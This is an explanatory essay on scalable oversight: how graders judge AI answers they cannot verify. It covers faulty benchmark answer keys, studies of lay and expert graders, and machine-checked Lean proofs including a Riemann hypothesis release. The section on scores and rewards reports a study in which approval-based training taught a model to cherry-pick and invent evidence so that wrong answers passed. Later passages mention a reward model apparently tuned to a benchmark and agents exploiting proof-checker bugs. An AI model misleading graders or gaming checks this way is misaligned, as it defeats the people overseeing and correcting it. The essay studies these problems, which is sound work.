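# How humans can check AI claims in fields where they have no shared way of judging them

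## What a grader relies on when judging a claim

In most fields, people know how to check one another's work. A chemist repeats a colleague's measurement, and a mathematician reads a proof line by line. But artificial intelligence (AI) systems now also give answers that no established method can check, or that are too long and too hard for the people who know the method. Research on this problem belongs largely to scalable oversight, the study of how weaker judges might supervise systems more capable than themselves.

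A grader is anyone whose task is to judge whether an AI system's answer is correct, such as a paid worker going through hundreds of answers or a physicist auditing a test. The grader must know what the question means and what would count as evidence against the answer, and then look for that evidence. Graders rarely work all this out alone. They rely on a shared practice, meaning the agreed terms, tests and trained judgement that a community uses to settle whether a claim of a given kind is true. Philosophers disagree about whether a claim can be true if no such practice could ever establish it, but people in a clinic or laboratory can grade answers without resolving that question.

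### What a shared practice supplies

Suppose an AI system reads a patient's file and states that the patient has diabetes. A doctor can mark this right or wrong partly because the word has a settled meaning. *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (American Diabetes Association, 2025) sets the threshold at an A1C of 6.5%. A1C is the percentage of a person's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, that has glucose bound to it, and it reflects blood sugar over the past two or three months. The association also accepts several direct measurements of glucose, and acknowledges that the different tests identify somewhat different people as having diabetes. The meaning is therefore partly a decision by the association, which counts someone with two A1C results above the threshold as having diabetes even if a fasting glucose test falls below its own threshold.

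A physics question can leave out information needed to judge its answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a test question that asked for the lowest energy of a model of interacting quantum spins, to three decimals. The question did not state which of two common conventions it used for the spins, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. A physicist could have defended either answer, but a grader who expected one would have marked the other wrong. An expert fixed the question by adding the missing formula.

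Diagnosis also follows a procedure. The laboratory has to use a method certified by NGSP, the body that standardises A1C tests. Unless high blood sugar is already unmistakable, the doctor also needs a second abnormal result. For example, an A1C reading of 7.0% followed by one of 6.8% confirms the diagnosis. If two different tests disagree, the doctor repeats the one with the result above the diagnostic threshold.

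People trained in the procedure then have to reach the same verdict. The College of American Pathologists checks whether they do by mailing samples of the same blood to laboratories three times a year, with about 2,500 laboratories in the latest round. *College of American Pathologists (CAP) GH5 Survey Data* (Rohlfing, 2026) reports that on each of five samples, between 96.8% and 98.8% of the results came within 6% of the reference value. That is close agreement, but not close enough to settle every case near the 6.5% threshold for diagnosing diabetes. One sample had a reference value of 6.34%, below the threshold, but the 205 laboratories that used one model of analyser averaged 6.55%, above it. Repeating the test on the same machine would repeat the bias, but a glucose test would not share it.

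The procedure draws on a record of past mistakes. NGSP's *Background* recounts that a nine-year trial ending in 1993 showed that A1C tracks the risk of complications from diabetes, but laboratories were using methods that had not been standardised. An early remedy, a single calibration material, worked for some methods and failed for others, because processed material can behave differently from patients' blood. The programme that began in 1996 therefore compares methods on fresh samples. Doctors have since learned that anaemia, pregnancy and kidney failure can all distort an A1C reading, and that one genetic variant, which 11% of Black people in the United States carry, lowers it by about 0.8 percentage points in men. A man with the variant could have a reading of 6.2% when another man with the same blood sugar would have 7.0%, and a grader who didn't know about the variant would mark "no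 diabetes" as correct.

### Finding an answer and checking one

Grading is feasible because checking an answer often takes far less work than producing it. For example, a simple way to find two whole numbers larger than 1 whose product is 8051 is to try dividing it by each prime in order. The first 22 primes fail before 83 works, giving 97 as the other factor. Checking that answer takes one line of arithmetic, 83 × 97 = 8300 − 249 = 8051.

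The pair 83 and 97 is a certificate: something supplied with a claim that lets others confirm it with far less work than finding it took. Whoever does the multiplication needs no opinion about the person or machine that found the factors. Some claims bring nothing so convenient. The number 8053 is prime, and a person who asserts this has no pair of factors to hand over; the obvious check is to go through all the primes up to 89 again. (Mathematicians do have certificates for primes, but these rest on more theory than multiplication does.)

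As numbers grow, the gap in difficulty between finding their factors and checking them widens quickly. RSA, a widely used method of encryption, depends on that gap. The RSA challenge numbers, each the product of two large primes, are public tests of how hard factoring is. On 3 September 2026 Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, reported that Eric Lu had factored one with 260 digits, or 862 bits. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, factored an 896-bit one with Claude, the company's AI model. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and that the job took ten days and about as much computing as one GPU does in 30 years. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the 270-digit number and its two 135-digit factors, which any laptop can multiply in an instant.

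A reader can partly check the factors of RSA-896 by hand. They end in 919 and 489; 919 × 489 is 449,391, and RSA-896 does end in 391. A great many wrong pairs would also pass this check. A wrong answer that a check accepts is a false positive, and multiplying the numbers in full rules that out. But the multiplication confirms only that these two numbers give RSA-896. Claims about how much of the work Claude did, or about the longer keys in everyday use, need their own evidence. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, considers one of those longer keys, RSA-2048, still out of reach for conventional computers.

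### Ground truth and answer keys

Most answers come without a certificate, so people who want to measure an AI system build a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with recorded answers, and count how often the system's answers match. The recorded answers, called the answer key, are easily confused with ground truth, which is the correct answer established independently of the system under test. The benchmark uses the key as ground truth, but the key may contain mistakes. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), keys rarely change after release, and the makers of later benchmarks copy them, errors included.

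Answer keys in physics benchmarks are often unreliable. Ansari and colleagues had specialists review items from six physics benchmarks and trace each apparent error to its source. Of 308 apparent errors, 194 came from wrong reference answers or questions with a missing assumption, 95 came from the grading, and 19 came from the AI model. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. On one benchmark, the score of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the specialists removed the defective questions and corrected the grading. For four of the six benchmarks, the audit covered only questions where the model had failed every attempt, so it would have missed wrong answers that matched a wrong key.

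Expertise does not guarantee a reliable answer key either. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes a study in which specialists with doctorates verified claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers slipped in some claims whose answers they already knew, and the specialists got 60.8% of those right. Verifying one sentence could mean reading several papers and comparing them. The specialists did much better when an AI checker that disagreed with a recorded answer had to submit evidence, which they weighed against the original rationale. Over four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. *DeepFact* (2026), the paper behind the resulting test set of 621 claims, reports that experts who rechecked their work about a month later agreed with their earlier verdicts 92.7% of the time, though they may have repeated some of the same mistakes.

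An answer key written by people also becomes unreliable when the answers being graded are better than the key's. Manheim illustrates this with chess in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*. Starting in 1970, grandmasters could have graded the moves of chess programs, and for decades their grades would have ranked the programs about correctly. By the late 1990s, a program might have lost a mark for finding a better move than the grandmaster's. Chess programs can instead play each other to show which is stronger, but few other fields have a way around the problem.

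### Four situations

How much a grader's verdict is worth depends on what the grader has to go on, and four situations cover the cases.

In the mildest case, a way of judging the claim exists, but the grader has no training in it. For example, a patient who asks a chatbot whether a single A1C of 6.6% means diabetes cannot judge the reply, but a doctor could do so immediately.

In other fields, people share a way of judging claims, but the answer is too long or too hard for them to check. An extreme example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude and released in November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the proof-checking software, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but the proof is 17 million lines of code. The specialists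 at Amazon had much the same difficulty checking even a single sentence if it drew on enough papers.

Other claims fall outside every existing practice but have consequences that one of those practices can test. Manheim imagines an AI system that diagnoses cancer from a scan on which no human can see it. Radiologists cannot judge the diagnosis when the system makes it, but a year later the patient may have a tumour that doctors can diagnose in the ordinary way. Somebody would then have to go back and compare the two diagnoses, which Manheim thinks is unlikely, and in the meantime the system's correct answer counts against it.

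The last group consists of claims for which people have no practice for judging either the claim or its consequences. An AI system might declare an act wrong for reasons it can state only in concepts no human has, and the claim might have no observable consequences. An AI translation of whale calls would be just as hard to judge if it implied nothing about what whales do.

A claim can move from one of these situations to another. Before standardisation, two laboratories that disagreed about a patient's A1C had no common reference, and the 1996 programme gave them one. Its founders could rely on a 1993 trial that had linked A1C to damage in the eyes, kidneys and nerves, which doctors already knew how to recognise without an A1C test. Such evidence will not always be available.

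### When a verdict becomes a score or a reward

Graders mark each claim "correct" or "incorrect", and the mark looks the same whether they knew the answer or guessed. Evaluators add up the marks into a score, which people use to compare models and choose between them. Developers also use such marks in training, rewarding the answers that a grader or an automatic check accepts so that the model produces more like them.

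How much grading errors harm training depends on their pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic checks and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning down. A check that reliably accepts some kind of wrong answer does more harm, because a model can learn to produce that kind. Human graders who don't know enough to judge a claim are likely to make such consistent errors, because they have to rely on other features of the answer. Research cited in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive or long.

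To test what happens when training rewards approval, Wen and colleagues trained a small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using a reward that imitated human verdicts. Graders then had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. They approved the model's answers 6.0 percentage points more often after training than before, although the answers were barely more likely to be correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that graders accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model had learned to cherry-pick evidence from the passage, and sometimes to invent it. Graders could have caught much of this with more time, because they could read the passage themselves. The model was also small even for 2024, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. Such training could not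 have helped a model pass off wrong factors of RSA-896, because a grader can multiply them and see that the product is wrong.

Models can also learn the errors in an answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* examined reward models, which give AI systems rewards during training, on items whose recorded answers were wrong. One leading reward model agreed with the wrong answer 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. This would be consistent with the model having seen the benchmark during its own training or having been tuned to score well on it.

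## How people grade answers they cannot check themselves

A grader who doesn't know enough to judge an answer can look things up, ask the AI system about its reasoning, or trust the system because it is usually right. In experiments, many people who began by looking things up or asking questions ended up trusting the system anyway. Experts also make mistakes when an answer would take hours to check, and some of those mistakes get into answer keys.

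### Checking an answer by searching online

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether people without specialist training could tell when an AI model was wrong. They hired 106 freelancers and gave each of them 48 two-answer questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a longer version of the paper, includes a question asking for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differ in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*.

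For each question, participants first recorded how likely they thought each option was. They then read an answer and explanation from OpenAI's model GPT-4, knowing only that GPT-4 was right most of the time. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%). About half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For the funeral sentence, one question was what *klaku* means. Everyone then searched online for about 20 minutes, without using chatbots, and recorded a final judgement.

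Participants with the research questions chose the right option 73% of the time and those without them 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Each participant did about 16 hours of research, at 20 minutes a question. Someone who did no research and copied GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75%.

Ten other people answered the same questions by searching the web, without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more than those in the main study. Two people got 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in that study, while two others got 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing GPT-4's answers lowered scores in the main study, but some people could find most of the answers without them.

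Overall, participants roughly doubled the odds they gave to the correct option between reading GPT-4's answer and finishing their search. But GPT-4 was right on three questions out of four, so anything that made people trust it more would have had a similar effect. When GPT-4 was wrong, participants also became more confident in its answer after searching, though by less than when it was right. This happened even in a second wave of participants, who earned a $15 bonus for every correct answer.

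Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. The participants' explanations fit that account. One who had accepted a wrong answer reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another could not follow a legal question and leaned towards GPT-4's answer because GPT-4 was right more often than not.

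Trusting a source that is right 75% of the time is reasonable for someone who cannot do better. But finding no errors in an answer is weak further evidence if the grader's search would miss most errors. Suppose a grader starts out 75% sure of an answer and would never find anything that contradicted a correct one. If the search would expose 80% of wrong answers, finding nothing raises the probability that the answer is right to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2), or about 94%. If it would expose only 10% of them, the probability rises only to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.9), or about 77%.

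Many of the participants' searches were probably of the weaker kind. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, specialists judged that only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to point a layperson towards the right answer. A participant could research every suggestion, find that everything agreed with GPT-4, and be no closer to noticing the mistake. One participant described doing more or less that.

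Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple kinds of help, on two-option questions, with lay graders. Experts or people using a stronger method might do better. The study also used a 2023 version of GPT-4 that nobody had trained to win these graders over. A model trained on human approval, like the one Wen and colleagues studied, might have misled Recchia's participants more often.

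### Questioning the AI system

Before the main study, Recchia and colleagues tried letting graders talk to the model. They recruited 192 people online, gave each four questions from the same subjects, and let them chat with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Participants answered 55% of the questions correctly before the chat and 71% after. GPT-3.5 had scored 75% when the researchers asked it the questions directly.

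Half of the participants first read two arguments, one for each option, both written by an OpenAI model. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others. The arguments showed no clear overall benefit, but an unplanned analysis suggested that they helped on questions where GPT-3.5 was wrong. Debate extends this idea by having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

In 72 conversations, a participant reached the right answer although GPT-3.5 had got the question wrong beforehand. The researchers read all 72. In 40, the participant had got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model supported the right answer during the chat, so the participant only had to agree with it. Six participants had learned nothing useful, and four seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant. The 40 real successes often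 depended on the model being inconsistent, and errors would have been much harder to detect if the model had given a coherent but wrong account throughout.

A grader can reach a correct verdict through bad reasoning or luck. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most studies of oversight record whether a judge accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones, but few record whether a judge who rejects an answer has found the error. They built a collection of flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, most of them with expert notes on the errors. Some items are arguments that reach the right verdict on a computer program but misidentify its faults. A grader persuaded by one of these would be marked correct but might well miss the same fault in the next program.

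### Answering what you know and trusting the AI on the rest

An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues in 2022 had more encouraging results. People who answered difficult questions with a chatbot's help did better than either the chatbot alone or people working without it. Bowman's team suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the chatbot and asking it for specific facts.

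Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts and found a different pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best on questions where they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the chatbot.

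The evidence for this is indirect. People probably send more messages about questions they find hard, and they would get more of those wrong whatever strategy they used. The rule also cannot explain the gains on the experiment's other test, QuALITY, which asked about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. Participants had no prior knowledge of these stories, and the number of messages made no clear difference.

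If the rule explains the gains on factual questions, those gains will shrink as models improve. Suppose a person feels sure of the answer to 30% of the questions, is right on 95% of those, and copies the model on the rest. If the model's accuracy is *m* on both groups of questions, the person's overall accuracy is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × *m*. The person's gain over the model alone is 0.3 × (0.95 − *m*).

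| Accuracy of the model alone | Accuracy of a person following the rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70.5% | +10.5 points |
| 80% | 84.5% | +4.5 points |
| 90% | 91.5% | +1.5 points |
| 98% | 97.1% | −0.9 points |

Once the model is more than 95% accurate, this person lowers accuracy by overruling it. Real gains would probably be smaller than the table suggests, because the model is likely to be right on many of the questions the person can answer. However accurate the model is, the rule catches none of its mistakes on the 70% of questions where the person has to defer. When Recchia and colleagues chose questions that their participants were unlikely to know, the advantage over the model disappeared.

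### Why difficult tests collect wrong answers

Answers that experts write in advance can also be wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions at about doctoral level. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, used one of those tools and a group of outside experts to audit the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the recorded answers and supported about 50%, and that the other 20% depended on interpretation. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the exam, later ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

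Haste contributed to the errors in Humanity's Last Exam. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. The exam's designers also wanted questions that leading AI models failed, and selecting for failure raises the share of questions whose official answers are wrong.

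Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and the answer key is wrong for 50 of them. A model solves 90% of the 950 sound questions and fails the other 95. It also appears to fail nearly all of the 50 faulty questions, because a correct answer does not match the key. A test made up of these failures has about 145 questions, and about a third of them are faulty, compared with 5% of the submissions. If the model solved 98% of the sound questions, only 19 of those would remain alongside the 50 faulty ones, and nearly three quarters of the test would be faulty.

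The exam's physics questions are similar. Ansari and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of the 202 text-only questions, and the grading program rejected every attempt on 98 of them. Reviewers found a faulty question or a wrong recorded answer in 86 of the 98. The grading program made a mistake on four others, and the model was wrong on the remaining eight. So about 43% of the 202 questions were faulty, and possibly more, because the reviewers did not examine the questions where the program accepted the model's answer.

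One of the wrong answers in the key is easy to spot. The question describes how four stars appear to two observers and asks for a ratio of two quantities, each of the form 1 − cos θ. The key gave −√2, but a cosine is never greater than 1, so the ratio can't be negative. The question's author had found the correct expression but made an arithmetic mistake in the last step. The correct answer is 2 − √2, or about 0.59, which is the answer GPT-5.6-Sol gave.

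Most of the 98 cases took more judgement, and the reviewers had limits of their own. They were doctoral students in physics who saw an AI-written review of each case alongside the question. Two students reviewed 84 of the cases, and a third reviewer decided the 24 on which they disagreed. In 13 of those disagreements, one student blamed the exam and the other blamed the model. Counting all 13 against the model would still leave at least 73 faulty questions, so the main finding would still hold. But comparing the students' verdicts would not reveal cases where the AI-written review misled both in the same way. For two other benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues asked reviewers to sketch their own approach before reading the recorded solution, which gives some protection against being swayed by it.

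### When the model's answer is better than the key

Correcting an answer key is easier when the person who wrote it is still available and knows the method. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists in theoretical physics for 50 unpublished research problems. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less to solve, and each has a definite answer that is hard to guess. When a solution was a formula, the researchers usually asked for its value at particular inputs, so they could compare numbers and avoid arguments over notation.

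OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working on its own with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of less than $3 each. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but consulting the specialists revealed subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. In each case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. The one problem it failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. None of the five systems in the study solved it, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution stretches the wording of the question.

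The specialists had a much better starting point than Recchia's freelancers because they had worked through the problem themselves, and Astra's different answer gave them a reason to recheck their solution. If researchers recheck only the answers they have marked wrong, corrections to the key can only raise the model's score, and any mistake the model shares with the specialist stays in the key. Two independent calculations are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong decimal by accident, but some specialists had used AI tools while solving their problems, so the calculations were not always fully independent.

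### Auditing a disputed answer

Amazon's researchers made this kind of second look routine with a method they call audit-then-score, in which experts settle each dispute between an AI checker and the answer key before anyone scores the checker. The method raised their specialists' accuracy from 60.8% to 90.9% over three audits, each using a stronger checker.

*DeepFact* breaks down the results of the first audit, which raised accuracy to 80.4%. The researchers had hidden 143 claims with known answers among the rest, and the experts had initially judged 56 of them wrongly. The AI checker was right about 40 of the 56, and the experts accepted its correction on 32. The checker was wrong about the other 16 too, and the experts corrected none of them. It was also wrong about 23 claims that the experts had judged correctly, and they switched to its wrong verdict on four.

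The experts kept their correct verdict 19 of 23 times, so they were clearly not just deferring. Amazon's explanation is that an auditor can compare two specific cases, whereas an expert starting from scratch has to find all the evidence alone. These experts had also reached their own verdict before they saw the checker's, and each had published peer-reviewed research in the field. Recchia's participants also recorded an opinion in advance, but for most of them it was little more than a guess. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these advantages mattered most.

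The hidden claims were also unusual because the researchers had made 120 of the 143 by adding errors to genuine sentences. Someone who rejected every claim would have got about 84% right, more than the experts did after the first audit. Some of the experts' improvement may therefore have come from growing more suspicious rather than getting better at telling good claims from bad. Suspicion alone would work badly on ordinary claims from the same reports, only 27% of which are unsupported according to the final key.

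Auditing took less expert time than the original grading. The benchmark required more than 400 hours of expert work, and on its main test set about two thirds of the experts' time went into the first, unaided round. They judged all 621 claims in that round, but only 361, 247 and 182 in the three audits that followed, as disputes became rarer.

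## Machine-checked proofs that nobody has read

Amazon's audits still needed an expert to weigh the evidence on every disputed claim. In mathematics, a computer can take over most of that work if someone writes a formal proof, which is a proof whose every step a program can check. Formal proofs used to take a great deal of labor. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the one for the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, and a person reading one line a second without a break would need five months to read it.

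### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. The most popular among mathematicians is Lean. Suppose someone wants to use Lean to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. They first define a whole number *n* to be even if there is a whole number *k* such that *n* = *k* + *k*. They then state the theorem that for all whole numbers *m* and *n*, if both are even, then *m* + *n* is even.

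Because *m* and *n* are even, *m* equals *a* + *a* for some *a*, and *n* equals *b* + *b* for some *b*. The proof's author then proposes *a* + *b* as the number whose double is *m* + *n*. This works if (*a* + *a*) + (*b* + *b*) equals (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*), which follows from rules for rearranging sums that Lean's users have already proved.

Authors rarely spell out every step. They write short commands, such as one for rearranging a sum, and Lean expands each into a complete argument. A small separate program, the kernel, then checks the complete argument, so an error in the expansion doesn't put the result at risk. The kernel accepts a step only if it follows one of Lean's basic rules or uses something the kernel has already accepted.

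Every proof also rests on axioms, statements accepted without proof. Lean has three standard ones. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, the second lets an author pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third makes objects equal once they have been grouped as equivalent. An author can add more axioms, and a false one could make anything provable. An author can also leave a gap with the placeholder *sorry*, which Lean records as an extra axiom. A single command lists every axiom behind a theorem, so a reader can spot added axioms and gaps.

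Few authors build a proof from scratch. Any new proof can cite anything in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which has nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions from over 700 contributors.

### What a person still has to check

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement means what mathematicians think it means. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London proposes four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile, meaning Lean can process all of it without errors? Does it prove the statement it appears to prove? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

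Compiling the proof is simple in principle, but Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic had to provide one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A changed definition somewhere in millions of lines of code could also make a familiar-looking statement trivially true. To rule this out, someone writes the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and a comparison program checks that the AI's code proves exactly that statement.

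Buzzard illustrates the first question with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. A careless formal version covers all of Lean's whole numbers, which include 0, and is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous because Lean still accepts the proof.

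A formal statement can also be correct but weaker than a reader expects. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of 290 papers with code, Buzzard counted about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not promised that it would. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

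Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetries, and its statement in one AI-written library depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. He thinks the best evidence that these definitions are right is that an AI system from the company Axiom proved the theorem. A wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

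Even when a formal proof is valid and its statement is correct, it may not support the written proof that comes with it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and found that the Lean proof does not follow the written argument. An AI system translating a flawed argument into Lean can change it until the kernel accepts it, leaving the flaw in the written version.

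### The Riemann hypothesis, clause by clause

The Riemann hypothesis has a very short formal statement. It concerns the zeta function, ζ, which takes one complex number and gives another. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part. When the real part of *s* is greater than 1, ζ(*s*) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other complex number except *s* = 1. Its zeros, the values of *s* where ζ(*s*) = 0, determine how much the frequency of primes can differ from what is expected. The hypothesis is that every zero has real part ½, apart from the well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

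In words, Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is that for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any whole number *n*, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests the clauses by removing them one at a time. Without the clause about −2(*n* + 1), the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not ½. Lean's whole numbers start at 0, so the "+ 1" makes the excluded points start at −2.

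David Loeffler, who describes the work with Michael Stoll in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), first announced the formal statement without the clause "*s* is not 1". The zeta function grows without limit near 1 and has no value at 1 itself, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Because Lean defines 1/0 as 0, Mathlib's zeta function has an accidental value at 1, about −0.977. Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, noticed the problem. If the accidental value had been 0, the point *s* = 1 would have been a zero with real part 1, and the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Since the value isn't 0, the clause makes no difference.

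The final "½" also needs checking. Lean has several kinds of division, and dividing 1 by 2 as whole numbers gives 0. Here the real part of *s* is a real number, so Lean uses ordinary division and gets ½. A reader also has to trace "ζ" back to its definition in Mathlib, which experts in both Lean and number theory have examined.

The proof released in November also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Mathlib had no statement for this part, so the release includes its own. Two of those statements require the real part of *s* to be strictly greater than 0. Allowing it to equal 0 would make both false, because some of these functions have zeros there.

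### Errors in the kernel

Even if the statement is correct, a false proof can get through if the kernel has a bug. This happened in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture and Lean accepted the proof. The conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and keep repeating this, you will eventually reach 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had failed to check one part of a complicated definition. De Moura, who created Lean, and colleagues had a fix ready an hour after receiving a minimal example of the bug.

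The usual protection against such bugs is to run the proof through a second checker written by someone else. The Collatz "disproof" also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker, because that copy had an unrelated bug of its own. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, concluded in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic blog, 2026) that independent checking had a poor record. Paulson knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. Two days later de Moura described such cases. An AI system specialising in cybersecurity had since found other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. The up-to-date nanoda also no longer had the bug that let the Collatz proof through.

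Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with proofs of their own reliability. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how Breitner created one of these, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote the checker and its proof under Breitner's close supervision, and that Lean's official kernel checked the proof. The proof does not cover the software that turns con-leche into a running program, so Breitner also used AI to produce con-ron, a version in the programming language Rust. A bug in one language's tools is unlikely to appear in the other's.

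Some people worry that AI agents might look for kernel bugs instead of writing the proofs they were told to write. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to.

### November 2026

Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November as 175,187 files of Lean code, with no readable paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Andrew Sutherland of MIT began checking it the same day. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that every file compiled and that the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. The Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte, which ruled out tampering with their definitions. Two proof checkers accepted the complete proof of about 62 gigabytes, Nanoda in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Older copies of con-leche and con-ron could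 not process one construction in the proof and gave no verdict.

The Lean and Mathlib communities published their certification, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the next day. It goes through Buzzard's four questions in turn. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same complete proof. Two comparison programs had confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's exactly, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the proof. The checkers worked on a plain data file, so malicious code in the original could not have interfered with them.

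The certification covers only the Riemann hypothesis itself. For the generalised version, readers can turn to outside checks such as Sutherland's. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein reports that a separate check of all five theorems in the release, done at the University of Waterloo, also found no errors, and explains why the theorems' formal statements mean what they should.

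On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a new version of the proof that is about 76,000 lines long, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Within a day Rubinstein had confirmed that six checkers accepted it, two of them variants of Lean's official kernel. The wording of the five theorem statements is unchanged, but this version uses a different release of Mathlib. Sutherland found that some of the lower-level definitions differ between the two releases, and nobody had formally proved them equivalent.

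Claude played a part at almost every stage. It helped find the proof, wrote one of the main checkers and ran Sutherland's and Rubinstein's checks. That would be a serious weakness if the verdict depended on Claude, but people wrote the official kernel and nanoda, and dozens of people compiled the code themselves.

### Trusting a proof without understanding it

In their announcement, the communities express "full confidence" in the proof, and the checks justify that confidence. But the checks show only that the theorem is true, and the communities themselves look forward to work that will explain the proof's ideas. The dispute since November has mostly been about how much a proof is worth before anyone can explain it.

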